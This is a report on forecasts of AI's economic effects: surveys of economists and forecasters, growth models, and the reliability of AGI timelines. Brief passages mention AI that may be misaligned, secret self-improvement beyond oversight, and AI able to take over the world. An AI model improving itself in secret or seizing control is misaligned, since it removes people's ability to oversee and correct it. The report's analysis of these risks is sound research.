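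Both figures are far less than a thousandfold, but most research also needs laboratories, materials and patients. Suppose thinking accounts for half the cost of research and σ is 0.5. Even unlimited thinking would only double research effort, giving roughly two years of progress in one. To get three years of progress in one, thinking would have to account for about two-thirds of the cost, and to get ten, more than 90%. Ten years of progress in one is therefore easier to believe in mathematics than in medicine.

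The speakers asked why countries don't already train many more scientists if extra research is so valuable. Nobody proposes spending 10% of the economy to double the number of top researchers. Edelman replied that training and employing people is expensive, and that AI could make it cheap to run huge numbers of experiments at once. This works best for software, where an experiment needs only a computer, and would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

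Korinek and colleagues found that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take time to build up. They think their estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

Edelman was most uncertain about what would happen if AI became much more intelligent than people. Sevilla imagined replacing everyone in the world with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, and guessed that the world would then move about twice as fast. Edelman agreed, but wondered how much faster AI would improve if it applied that intelligence to its own development.

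Economists have very little evidence to settle this. They can study what happens when a country hires more scientists, but nobody has seen a researcher far more intelligent than von Neumann, who was at the top of the human range. If the estimate of twice as fast is right, growth would rise from 2% to about 4%, so greater intelligence alone wouldn't cause explosive growth.

### What can current growth figures show?

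AI has had only a modest effect on official American growth figures so far, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Karger and colleagues report that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% a year in the medium term and 1.7% in the long term. Total factor productivity, the output firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by an average of 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti.

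Investment has changed much more. American firms now spend about $400 billion a year on computing equipment, almost three times as much as in 2023. But GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. ColoradoBiz reports that computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre. If all that equipment came from abroad, a $10 billion data centre would add only about $2.5 billion to American GDP.

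The statistics also miss some work that Americans do. Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California, pays a factory in Taiwan $5,000 to make it and sells it abroad for $30,000. (These prices are invented.) Much of the $25,000 difference comes from design work done in the United States, but official figures can leave that value out because the chip never enters the country. Epoch AI estimates that gaps of this kind make American growth look about 0.3 percentage points lower than it is.

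Economists at Goldman Sachs made a similar argument in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that they calculated AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from official figures. That is about half a percent of the American economy over nearly three years. The missing output is much too small to suggest that explosive growth has already begun.

Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that the American AI sector's output was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP. After adjusting for quality, they find that it grew by more than 2,000% a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), mostly because the cost of a given amount of AI work has fallen so quickly. As with computers, a product can improve enormously and still have a small effect on the whole economy if using much more of it requires other things that remain scarce.

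We can't tell from current growth which model is right, because most of them predict small effects at this stage. Ordinary growth today is what Acemoglu would expect, but it could also be the start of a much larger change. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change comes after 2027.

Official growth figures may be harder to interpret by the time the scenarios separate. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* says the gap in the statistics could widen to 2 percentage points by 2028. Sevilla expected AI to raise American growth from 2% to 4% by 2030, so a gap that large could hide the entire increase.

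## Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Forecasts of AI's effect on annual economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 30%. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected 14 of them and listed what each one assumes. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and less over its current economic effect, how fast firms will adopt it and how easily its work can replace people's.

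Karger and colleagues tested this claim with a survey and concluded the opposite. If Cunningham is right, growth forecasts should converge as it becomes clear what AI can do, but if Karger's group is right, two economists could see AI take over every desk job and still disagree about whether growth will be 3% or 30%.

### What the published forecasts assume

The low forecasts mostly describe AI not much better than today's. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of American work tasks and that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI takes over 4.6% of all tasks. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund applied his method to Europe and also found a small effect, about 0.2 points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and the bank Goldman Sachs also studied existing kinds of generative AI. The highest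 forecasts come from models in which AI eventually does everything, such as Epoch AI's GATE and one by Korinek and his fellow economist Donghyun Suh.

| Forecast | What AI does | Effect on annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Takes over 4.6% of tasks within ten years | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton | Cuts labour costs by 25% on the tasks it automates, rising to 40% | +0.15 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Does up to a quarter of current work, none of it physical | +1.5 points |
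| Korinek and Suh | Masters every task within 20 years | Growth of about 18% |
| GATE | Takes over more and more tasks until it does them all | Growth of about 30% by 2035 |

Korinek and Suh's work fits Cunningham's argument best. They also ran their model with tasks of unlimited complexity, some of which AI can never do, a scenario they call "business as usual". Both versions use the same economics, so the difference in growth comes from what they assume AI can do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Korinek with Acemoglu in the same way, and lists which jobs AI can automate as the first of three sources of disagreement.

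But the forecasts in Cunningham's collection also differ in their economic assumptions. Acemoglu's 23% depends on what firms find worth buying as well as on what AI can do. If firms automated all the tasks that AI could affect, his estimate would be about four times as large, even if AI did not improve. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his formula but interpreted the evidence on each input differently, and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his figure.

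Goldman Sachs and GATE are even further apart. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 percentage points of extra growth from AI that can do up to a quarter of current work. In GATE, growth is 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks. The difference in automation is far too small to explain the gap in growth. In GATE, the world also invests enormous sums in AI, and whether anyone would do that is an economic question. Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

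Published forecasts can't separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy, because each author makes their own assumptions about both. A better test is to ask all forecasters to assume the same AI capabilities and predict how they would affect the economy.

### Asking everyone about the same AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Respondents forecast the American economy for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also estimated the probability of each scenario.

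In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days. It surpasses every freelance programmer, paralegal, clerk and customer service agent, and it can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the publishing contract. It can run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can work in any home or factory. The scenario requires AI to be able to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people, but it doesn't require firms to have adopted it.

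| Group | Chance of the rapid scenario | Growth in 2045–2049, overall | Growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The chances are averages, and the growth figures are medians.

These answers are hard to reconcile with Cunningham's view. Economists and AI professionals give almost the same chance of rapid progress, but their growth forecasts for that scenario differ by 1.8 percentage points. The gap between economists and Sevilla is much larger. He expected full cognitive automation to bring growth of about 10% a year even before robots took over physical work. In the rapid scenario, AI and robots are most of the way to full automation by 2030, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% some 15 to 20 years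 later.

Karger and colleagues calculate that growth of 3.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. But the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001, so the forecast is well within past experience.

The most common reason economists gave for expecting so little was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also thought an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change would cancel some of the gains, and that power plants, chip supply and data centres would limit how much AI anyone could run. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, and others worried that rapid progress could reduce output by causing unrest or driving people out of work.

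The forecasts for work show how large that last effect could be. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year by 2050, but expects the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from about 59% in 2030 to 55% in 2050. That fall would take almost 0.4 percentage points a year off economic growth.

Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some thought American GDP might stop being a useful measure, because it might not include an economy expanding into space or because the United States might no longer exist.

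### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Karger and colleagues also calculated how much of the spread in forecasts comes from disagreement about AI. They measured the spread as variance, the square of the standard deviation, because variance can be split into parts that add up to the total.

Each respondent gave low, middle and high estimates for growth overall and for growth in the rapid scenario. They put a 10% chance on growth falling below the low estimate and a 10% chance on it exceeding the high one. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of three estimates. They had no low and high estimates for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined those scenarios and calculated the average and variance that would make each person's answers consistent.

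They then pooled the curves. This is like choosing a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve for the scenario. Results vary from one draw to the next for four reasons:

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
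| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about the chance of rapid progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Of the disagreement between economists, about 98% is over what growth will be in a given scenario, and about 2% is over how likely rapid AI progress is. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern for employment, household income and the distribution of wealth.

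The medians show why the AI share is so small. If growth is 2.5% on average and there is a 14% chance of a scenario in which it is 3.5%, growth in the other scenarios must average about 2.34%:

0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.34 ≈ 2.5

So the rapid scenario adds only about 1.16 points. Not knowing which scenario will happen then produces a standard deviation of:

√(0.14 × 0.86) × 1.16 ≈ 0.4 points

Within the rapid scenario, the standard deviation of economists' pooled forecasts for 2045–2049 is 2.7 points, almost seven times as large.

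Disagreement about AI explains only part of that 0.4. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. If rapid progress adds 1.16 points to growth, increasing its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.15 points.

The method can also produce Cunningham's answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, two invented forecasters both expect growth of 2.0–2.4% without rapid progress. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress then accounts for 11% of the variance, compared with 3% for disagreement about growth within a scenario.

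The result therefore depends on how much the group expects AI to change growth. The variance due to disagreement about AI rises with the square of the growth that rapid progress adds. For the 2045–2049 forecasts, it would equal the variance within scenarios if economists expected rapid progress to add about eight times as much growth, or roughly ten percentage points, and nothing else changed. Sevilla expected a jump almost that large from full cognitive automation. Among people who share his economic assumptions, the arrival date of powerful AI could matter as much as Cunningham says. Most of the surveyed economists expect AI to change growth so little that their disagreements about AI hardly affect their forecasts.

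### Problems with the survey

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI professionals, of whom 121 (about 2.5%) are in the final sample. Only two of the 69 economists came from a separate list of especially well-known ones. European and less experienced economists were more likely to take part, so the researchers gave the others extra weight. They report that this had little effect on the main results. But this weighting can't correct for differences in outlook, and people willing to spend eight hours on questions about AI may think differently from those who ignored the invitation.

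Some answers were also inconsistent. Suppose an economist's overall growth forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point, or a variance of 1. The same economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points in that scenario, or a variance of 9. The rapid scenario alone then contributes 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 to the overall variance, which is more than the total of 1, whatever the economist forecasts for the other scenarios.

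Karger and colleagues put the share of such cases among economists at 11% to 21%, depending on the question, although their detailed results list about 6% to 16%. They left these cases out of the calculation, and they note that the problem could be the curves they fitted rather than the economists' beliefs. But an answer is more likely to fail this check if it combines a high chance of rapid progress with great uncertainty about the result, so they may have dropped some of the people who think AI matters most.

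They also counted growth above 10% as 10%, so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. This affects AI professionals most, because at least a quarter of them gave a middle estimate of 10% or more for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario. The cap reduces both kinds of disagreement, so it doesn't clearly favour either side. But it treats a forecast of 30% the same as one of 10%, which makes the percentages a poor guide to the argument over explosive growth.

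Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also makes the calculation count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, which a quarter of them put at 17% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. Their median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.8% with moderate progress, so raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60% lowers expected growth by about 0.35 percentage points, more than twice the effect of their disagreement about rapid progress. Correcting the calculation wouldn't reverse the result. If economists' estimates of the chance of slow progress have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the AI share of the variance would rise from 0.3% to roughly 1%, still far below 19%.

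Karger and colleagues say that economists mainly disagree about the effects of highly capable AI. Their figures only partly support this. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 19.4% of the variance, of which 12.4 percentage points come from the slow and moderate scenarios and 7 from the rapid one. Much of that disagreement may have little to do with AI, since economists also differ about immigration, ageing and trade.

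The dates don't line up well either. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025–2029, mostly before AI would reach that level. The second covers 2045–2049, when AI would have had at least another 14 years to improve. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 could still disagree about AI in 2045, and the calculation would again count this as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues similarly concede that, even for 2030, one person may picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid progress while another pictures something far beyond it.

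### Did economists believe the scenario?

Economists may also have forecast the effects of weaker AI than the rapid scenario describes. In that scenario, they expected AI to assist with about 24% of working hours in 2030, which slow adoption could explain. Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for their forecast that about 20% of the labour force would be in white-collar jobs in 2050, the same share as today, even though AI would have surpassed clerks and paralegals two decades earlier at no greater cost.

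Karger and colleagues looked for such discounting in respondents' written explanations. Those who departed from the scenario usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Because these departures were similar, the researchers think they explain little of the disagreement among respondents.

That is a reasonable answer about the spread of the forecasts, but not about their level. If economists leave out the robots, physical work still holds back growth in their forecasts, which makes 3.5% much less surprising. The researchers also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently beside the questions.

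Other comparisons support Karger and colleagues' conclusion without relying on the variance calculation. Economists who thought rapid progress more likely forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest. Economists on the LEAP panel, who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice that of the economists in the main survey. Yet both groups forecast overall growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029. For 2045–2049, the LEAP economists' forecast was 3.0%, half a percentage point higher than the other group's.

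The 98% figure is therefore too precise, and some of the disagreement counted as being about the economy is really about AI. But Cunningham's claim doesn't hold for these economists. If they doubted explosive growth only because they doubted that the AI would exist, many more of them should have forecast such growth when they assumed that it would. The claim fits published forecasts better, because they study AI ranging from a slightly better chatbot to machines that can do everything.

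### A pilot study of faster AI progress

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot that also separated AI progress from its consequences. They questioned ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. Participants estimated the chance that, for two years before 2029, effective compute would grow three times as fast as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the AI specialists and 8% among the superforecasters, the figure mentioned earlier.

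The two groups almost agreed once they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed, at 20.5%. Assuming a high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027. So at least one test result could resolve much of the groups' disagreement about the speed of AI progress.

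They disagreed much more about the consequences. The pilot covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the specialists' estimates remained many times higher.

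The participants' explanations complicate this apparent further support for Karger and colleagues. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. The groups were therefore partly imagining different AI, even though they had the same numerical definition of acceleration.

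METR calls the results only suggestive. The survey had 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few of them could have changed the medians considerably. METR wants to learn more about why the groups disagree before running a larger survey.

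## Why do people who name the same date expect different routes to it?

Suppose Ana and Ben both name 2040 as the year by which AI will do most office work. Ana expects AI to be good enough in 2030 but thinks firms will need ten years to hand the work over. Ben doesn't expect AI to be good enough until 2038, but he thinks firms will then need only two years.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good enough | 2030 | 2038 |
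| Time firms need to adopt it | 10 years | 2 years |
| AI does most office work | 2040 | 2040 |
| Expected in 2032 | AI can do the work, but few firms let it | AI can't do the work yet, but firms quickly use whatever it can do |

Suppose that by 2032 both have learned that firms adopt AI twice as fast as they assumed, but that progress in AI has stalled, so each adds four years to the date for capable AI. Ana now expects capable AI in 2034 and five years of adoption, which gives 2039. Ben expects it in 2042 and one year of adoption, which gives 2043. Ana's date has moved a year earlier and Ben's three years later, because Ana had expected adoption to take most of the time and Ben had expected the technology to. With adoption twice as fast, their dates would move in opposite directions for any delay in capability of between one and five years.

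They could also both be right about 2040 by luck. Suppose capable AI arrived in 2035 and adoption took five years. Ana would have predicted capable AI five years too early and overestimated the time adoption would take by five years. Ben would have predicted capable AI three years too late and underestimated adoption time by three years. Anyone who checked only the final date would call both forecasts correct. But the errors would have mattered to an investor who needed to know when AI would improve, or to a trade union that needed to know when firms would start using it.

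### Sevilla and Edelman, a year apart

Sevilla and Edelman's dates for full cognitive automation, 2034 and 2035, both came from rough guesses. On Epoch AI's podcast, they disagreed about much of what would happen before and after those dates.

Sevilla expected AI to write most code by 2030, but he thought engineers would still review most of it. He said companies care about security and wouldn't want software that only an AI understood. Edelman replied that customers might be nervous but would still buy the cheaper product. She also thought reviewers would soon stop being useful, because they would report a few supposed mistakes, learn that the AI had been right, and then approve everything. She allowed that review might continue if engineers' wages fell far enough to make it cheap.

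If checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, each engineer can approve at most ten times as much as before, however fast the AI writes. This limit matters more for engineers' jobs around 2030 than for the forecast after 2035, unless firms or governments insist that a person check everything.

They also disagreed about how far unskilled workers guided by AI could replace skilled ones. Edelman thought AI guidance might enable a billion or more people to do technical jobs. She expected the higher pay for skill to disappear first in office work, because clients can't tell a good professional from someone who passes on what AI wrote. Sevilla expected AI-guided workers to raise robot production by only about 50%, partly because so many people would be hard to move and coordinate.

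If robot production were growing tenfold a year, a 50% boost would mean reaching any given number of robots only about two months sooner. A billion newly skilled workers would change the forecast much more, because growth could speed up without waiting for robots. Those workers might even delay the robots, which would have to compete with cheap human labour.

Sevilla and Edelman also disagreed about whether running experiments in parallel could replace successive rounds of improvement. Sevilla thought engineers improve a machine by building one version, watching how people use it and then building the next, which takes time. Edelman suggested that a million experiments run at once could replace six or seven of these rounds. Her arithmetic works if each round means choosing the best of eight options, because seven rounds would then select one of about two million designs (8⁷), and a company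 that could test all of them at once would need only one round. She put the cost at tens of billions of dollars, perhaps $100 billion, which would be $100,000 per experiment.

But running a thousand experiments at once would replace just over three rounds, so each further doubling adds little. Engineers would also have to list the options in advance, and Sevilla argued that they discover many of them only by watching the last version in use. He accepted, though, that many companies could try different ideas at the same time. If Edelman is right, cheap robots could follow cognitive automation much sooner than Sevilla expects.

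Sevilla and Edelman disagree about what sets the pace after 2035, and this is the disagreement that could change the forecast most. Sevilla thought the pace depended on how early investors would start paying for the billions of robots needed to do people's physical work. Edelman thought it depended on whether greater intelligence would keep bringing greater returns, which is uncertain because evidence from human researchers may not apply to much cleverer AI. If those returns continue, growth could become explosive before robots matter, but otherwise it has to wait for factories to build the robots.

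Their exchange about capturing the Sun's entire energy output shows how widely they can differ as a result. Sevilla said the Sun produces about 10¹⁴ times as much energy as people do now. At 30% growth a year, energy production would take about 120 years to increase that much. Edelman suggested five years, which would require production to grow about 630-fold every year.

They also differed in how far apart their median and mode were. Sevilla's median of about 2044 means that he gives full cognitive automation by 2040 less than an even chance, so he must also doubt that the later parts of their story will happen on time. He thought progress could slow, for example, if investors found the returns too small to justify building ten times as much again. Edelman, whose median was closer to her mode, gives faster outcomes less than a 50% chance. She said she spends a lot of time on them because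 that is where her work could make the most difference, and a listener could easily mistake that interest for a prediction.

### Agreement about the next few years

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" show the opposite pattern. They predict very different things by 2035, but the two teams found little to disagree about before 2029. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, participants including Kapoor and Larsen tried to find strong disagreements about the near term and failed. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, then brought the two teams together and drafted the joint article that Asterisk published on 12 November 2025. It lists eleven points of agreement, five about the future and six about policy.

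| Subject | What all five authors accept | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology, and people whose tasks it takes over can probably switch to others | Whether it stops being normal shortly before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI | It would not be a normal technology if it were in use within ten years | Whether a laboratory can build it without long experience in the real world |
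| Benchmarks | AI will probably match experts on most existing ones within a few years | How close that brings AI to doing real jobs |
| The world in early 2029 | Much as in 2025, with people doing most work and AI still failing at some simple tasks | Whether those failures last five to ten years or much longer |
| Importance | At least as great as the internet's | Whether something far more important soon follows |
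| Alignment (making AI act as people intend) | Unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on AI more capable than people |
| Critical systems | Today's AI must not control them | Whether people could ever safely hand such decisions to AI |
| Transparency | Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems | – |
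| Government | It needs its own experts to follow AI | – |
| Spread through the economy | Generally good | – |
| Secret self-improvement | Dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether self-improvement would cause a large jump in ability at all |

Most of the open points depend on the last one. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team, calls the team's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor think those limits lie outside the AI, so a better design can't remove them. But they say in Asterisk that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

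Evidence about self-improvement should therefore change their minds more than another impressive test score would. The evidence so far doesn't settle the disagreement, since Chan and colleagues found that the loop was probably approaching the point where it could sustain itself but hadn't reached it. The five authors were working on measurements that could show in advance which future is coming. Without those measurements, the next few years could match both sides' expectations and leave the disagreement unresolved.

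Despite their opposite views of AI, they agreed that in early 2029 it would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction already looks doubtful. By July 2026, within eight months of the prediction, AI had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős and connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. Ord, in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), calls this impressive but says AI hasn't shown that it can choose the interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics. It is therefore arguable whether this counts as independent discovery, but it is at least close to a counterexample.

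### Why agreement is weak evidence

Forecasters who use the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth:

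*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters

If the correlation between forecasters is 0.5, ten of them provide as much information as 1.8 independent forecasters, and a hundred provide as much as 1.98. The equivalent number never exceeds two, however many forecasters are added.

The correlation among AI forecasters is probably high. Many of them use METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's figures for computing power, and they read each other's work. Sevilla and Edelman work at the same institute. Forecasters can also influence each other's estimates directly. When Kokotajlo forecast the arrival of the automated coder, his own calculation from Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that the gain in engineers' speed from AI doubles about every three and a half months. He used five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought growth was slower.

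In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo says that three methods of forecasting the automated coder "independently" gave almost the same date. They extrapolate AI's effect on engineers' speed, AI companies' revenue and time horizons, respectively. But the methods differ only in how they estimate the capability an automated coder needs. They all use the same model, with the same assumptions about computing power, to estimate when AI will reach that level. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement made him only slightly more confident, which seems right.

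Forecasters who work separately can still all be wrong because of the same unexpected event, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips. *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) shows that the total variance of a forecast is the variance among forecasters plus the variance of such shared shocks. Suppose five people forecast 2034, 2035, 2035, 2035 and 2036. Their dates have a standard deviation of 0.6 years. If shared shocks have a standard deviation of eight years, the total is √(0.6² + 8²), which is still about eight. Disagreement is a better guide to uncertainty over short periods in a stable environment, but forecasts of AI in the 2030s cover a long period in an unstable one.

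Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove this uncertainty. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2020), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that policymakers should assume a combined forecast is as uncertain as a typical group member's forecast.

Uncertainty also grows when a forecast multiplies several unknowns. Suppose someone arrives at a wait of ten years by multiplying three estimates, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the combined error is typically a factor of about 3.3, so the wait could easily be anything from 3 to 33 years. That range is lopsided, since it extends 7 years below the ten-year estimate and 23 years above it. Someone else could get ten years from three completely different estimates and be just as unsure.

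The possibility of slower progress extends the range of arrival dates further into the future. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) says the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would start to fall if it hadn't arrived by 2030, because companies probably can't keep expanding computing power at the current rate after that. Ord adds that if AGI hasn't arrived by the early or mid-2030s, it may need a conceptual breakthrough, which could take a very long time.

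Two people can share a median date for AGI and still disagree about how likely it is to arrive in a given year. One might give it a 10% chance in each year from 2027 to 2030 and 3% in each year after that, while the other gives it 5.2% in every year from 2027. If each figure is the chance that AGI arrives that year if it hasn't already, both medians fall in late 2039.

| | 10% a year, then 3% | 5.2% every year |
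|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 34% | 19% |
| Median | 2039 | 2039 |
| 90% chance by | 2092 | 2070 |

The first forecaster has more reason to prepare for AGI before 2030, and also more reason to plan for its not arriving for decades.

### What to publish besides a date

Forecasters should say whether their date is a mode, a median or something else. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared its old modal date with its new model's output. That output came from setting every input to its median, which can give a different date from the median of many simulations. The newspapers also reported the website's default forecast as Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's inputs. The group accepts some of the blame for not displaying its old medians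 or its new mode prominently.

The probabilities for different periods are more useful than any single year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by American presidential term. The chance is 28% during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. The most likely year is 2028 and the median is 2030, but Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five. His own median, for AI powerful enough to take over the world and double the rate of scientific progress, is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

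It also helps to show how a forecaster adjusted a model's result to reach a personal forecast, so that readers who disagree with an adjustment can undo it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead's model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowers it to 60% because the model seems overconfident. Lifland moves his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Any conditions, such as AI Futures' assumption that governments don't slow AI down, should also appear beside the date.

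Finally, forecasters should publish a date for each step and say what they expect to see along the way. Edelman pointed out that AI will look far more advanced in two years even if progress is slower than she expects, so people will be tempted to move their dates earlier just because they are impressed. Written predictions make that harder. Ana could write now that by 2032 AI will be able to run a company's accounts for a year, but that fewer than one firm in five will let it. If by then AI can't do the job but half of all firms use it for the parts it can do, she will know she was wrong about both steps, even if 2040 still looks like a good guess.

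## How reliable have long-range AI forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 or 2040 yet, but it is possible to check forecasts whose dates have passed and to compare the assumptions behind longer-range ones with what has happened since. Forecasters have underestimated progress on AI tests more often than they have overestimated it. But two famous predictions that AI would soon replace drivers and radiologists were wrong.

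### Models based on computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such an AI using several comparisons with biology, including the computation that a human brain does and all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated when a company could afford that much computing power. Her median forecast was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later, according to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

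In 2023 Tom Davidson published a related model that also let AI speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* puts its median at 2043, and that of Cotra's model at 2053, slightly later than her own date. The blog compares both models' assumptions about yearly growth with Epoch AI's later estimates:

| | Assumed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
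| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

A trillionfold increase in effective compute takes 22 years at the assumed rate but less than 12 at the estimated rate. Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of the error came from algorithms. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached.

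When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. The amount of compute transformative AI needs is still a guess, so this result doesn't confirm 2030, and no one has proved 2050 wrong. Astral Codex Ten calls a date in the 2050s implausible, but it is comparing one forecast with others. A stronger criticism is that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for very uncertain inputs.

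### Surveys of AI researchers

The date in the AI Impacts survey has moved earlier every time:

| Survey year | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The "every task" date moved by 19 years in total, 13 of them between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters who have already taken all the evidence into account should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance, so the dates alone are weak evidence that researchers are too cautious.

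Their forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027, and a year later they said 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI was able to do this by 2024 at the latest, and possibly in 2023.

### Forecasting tournaments

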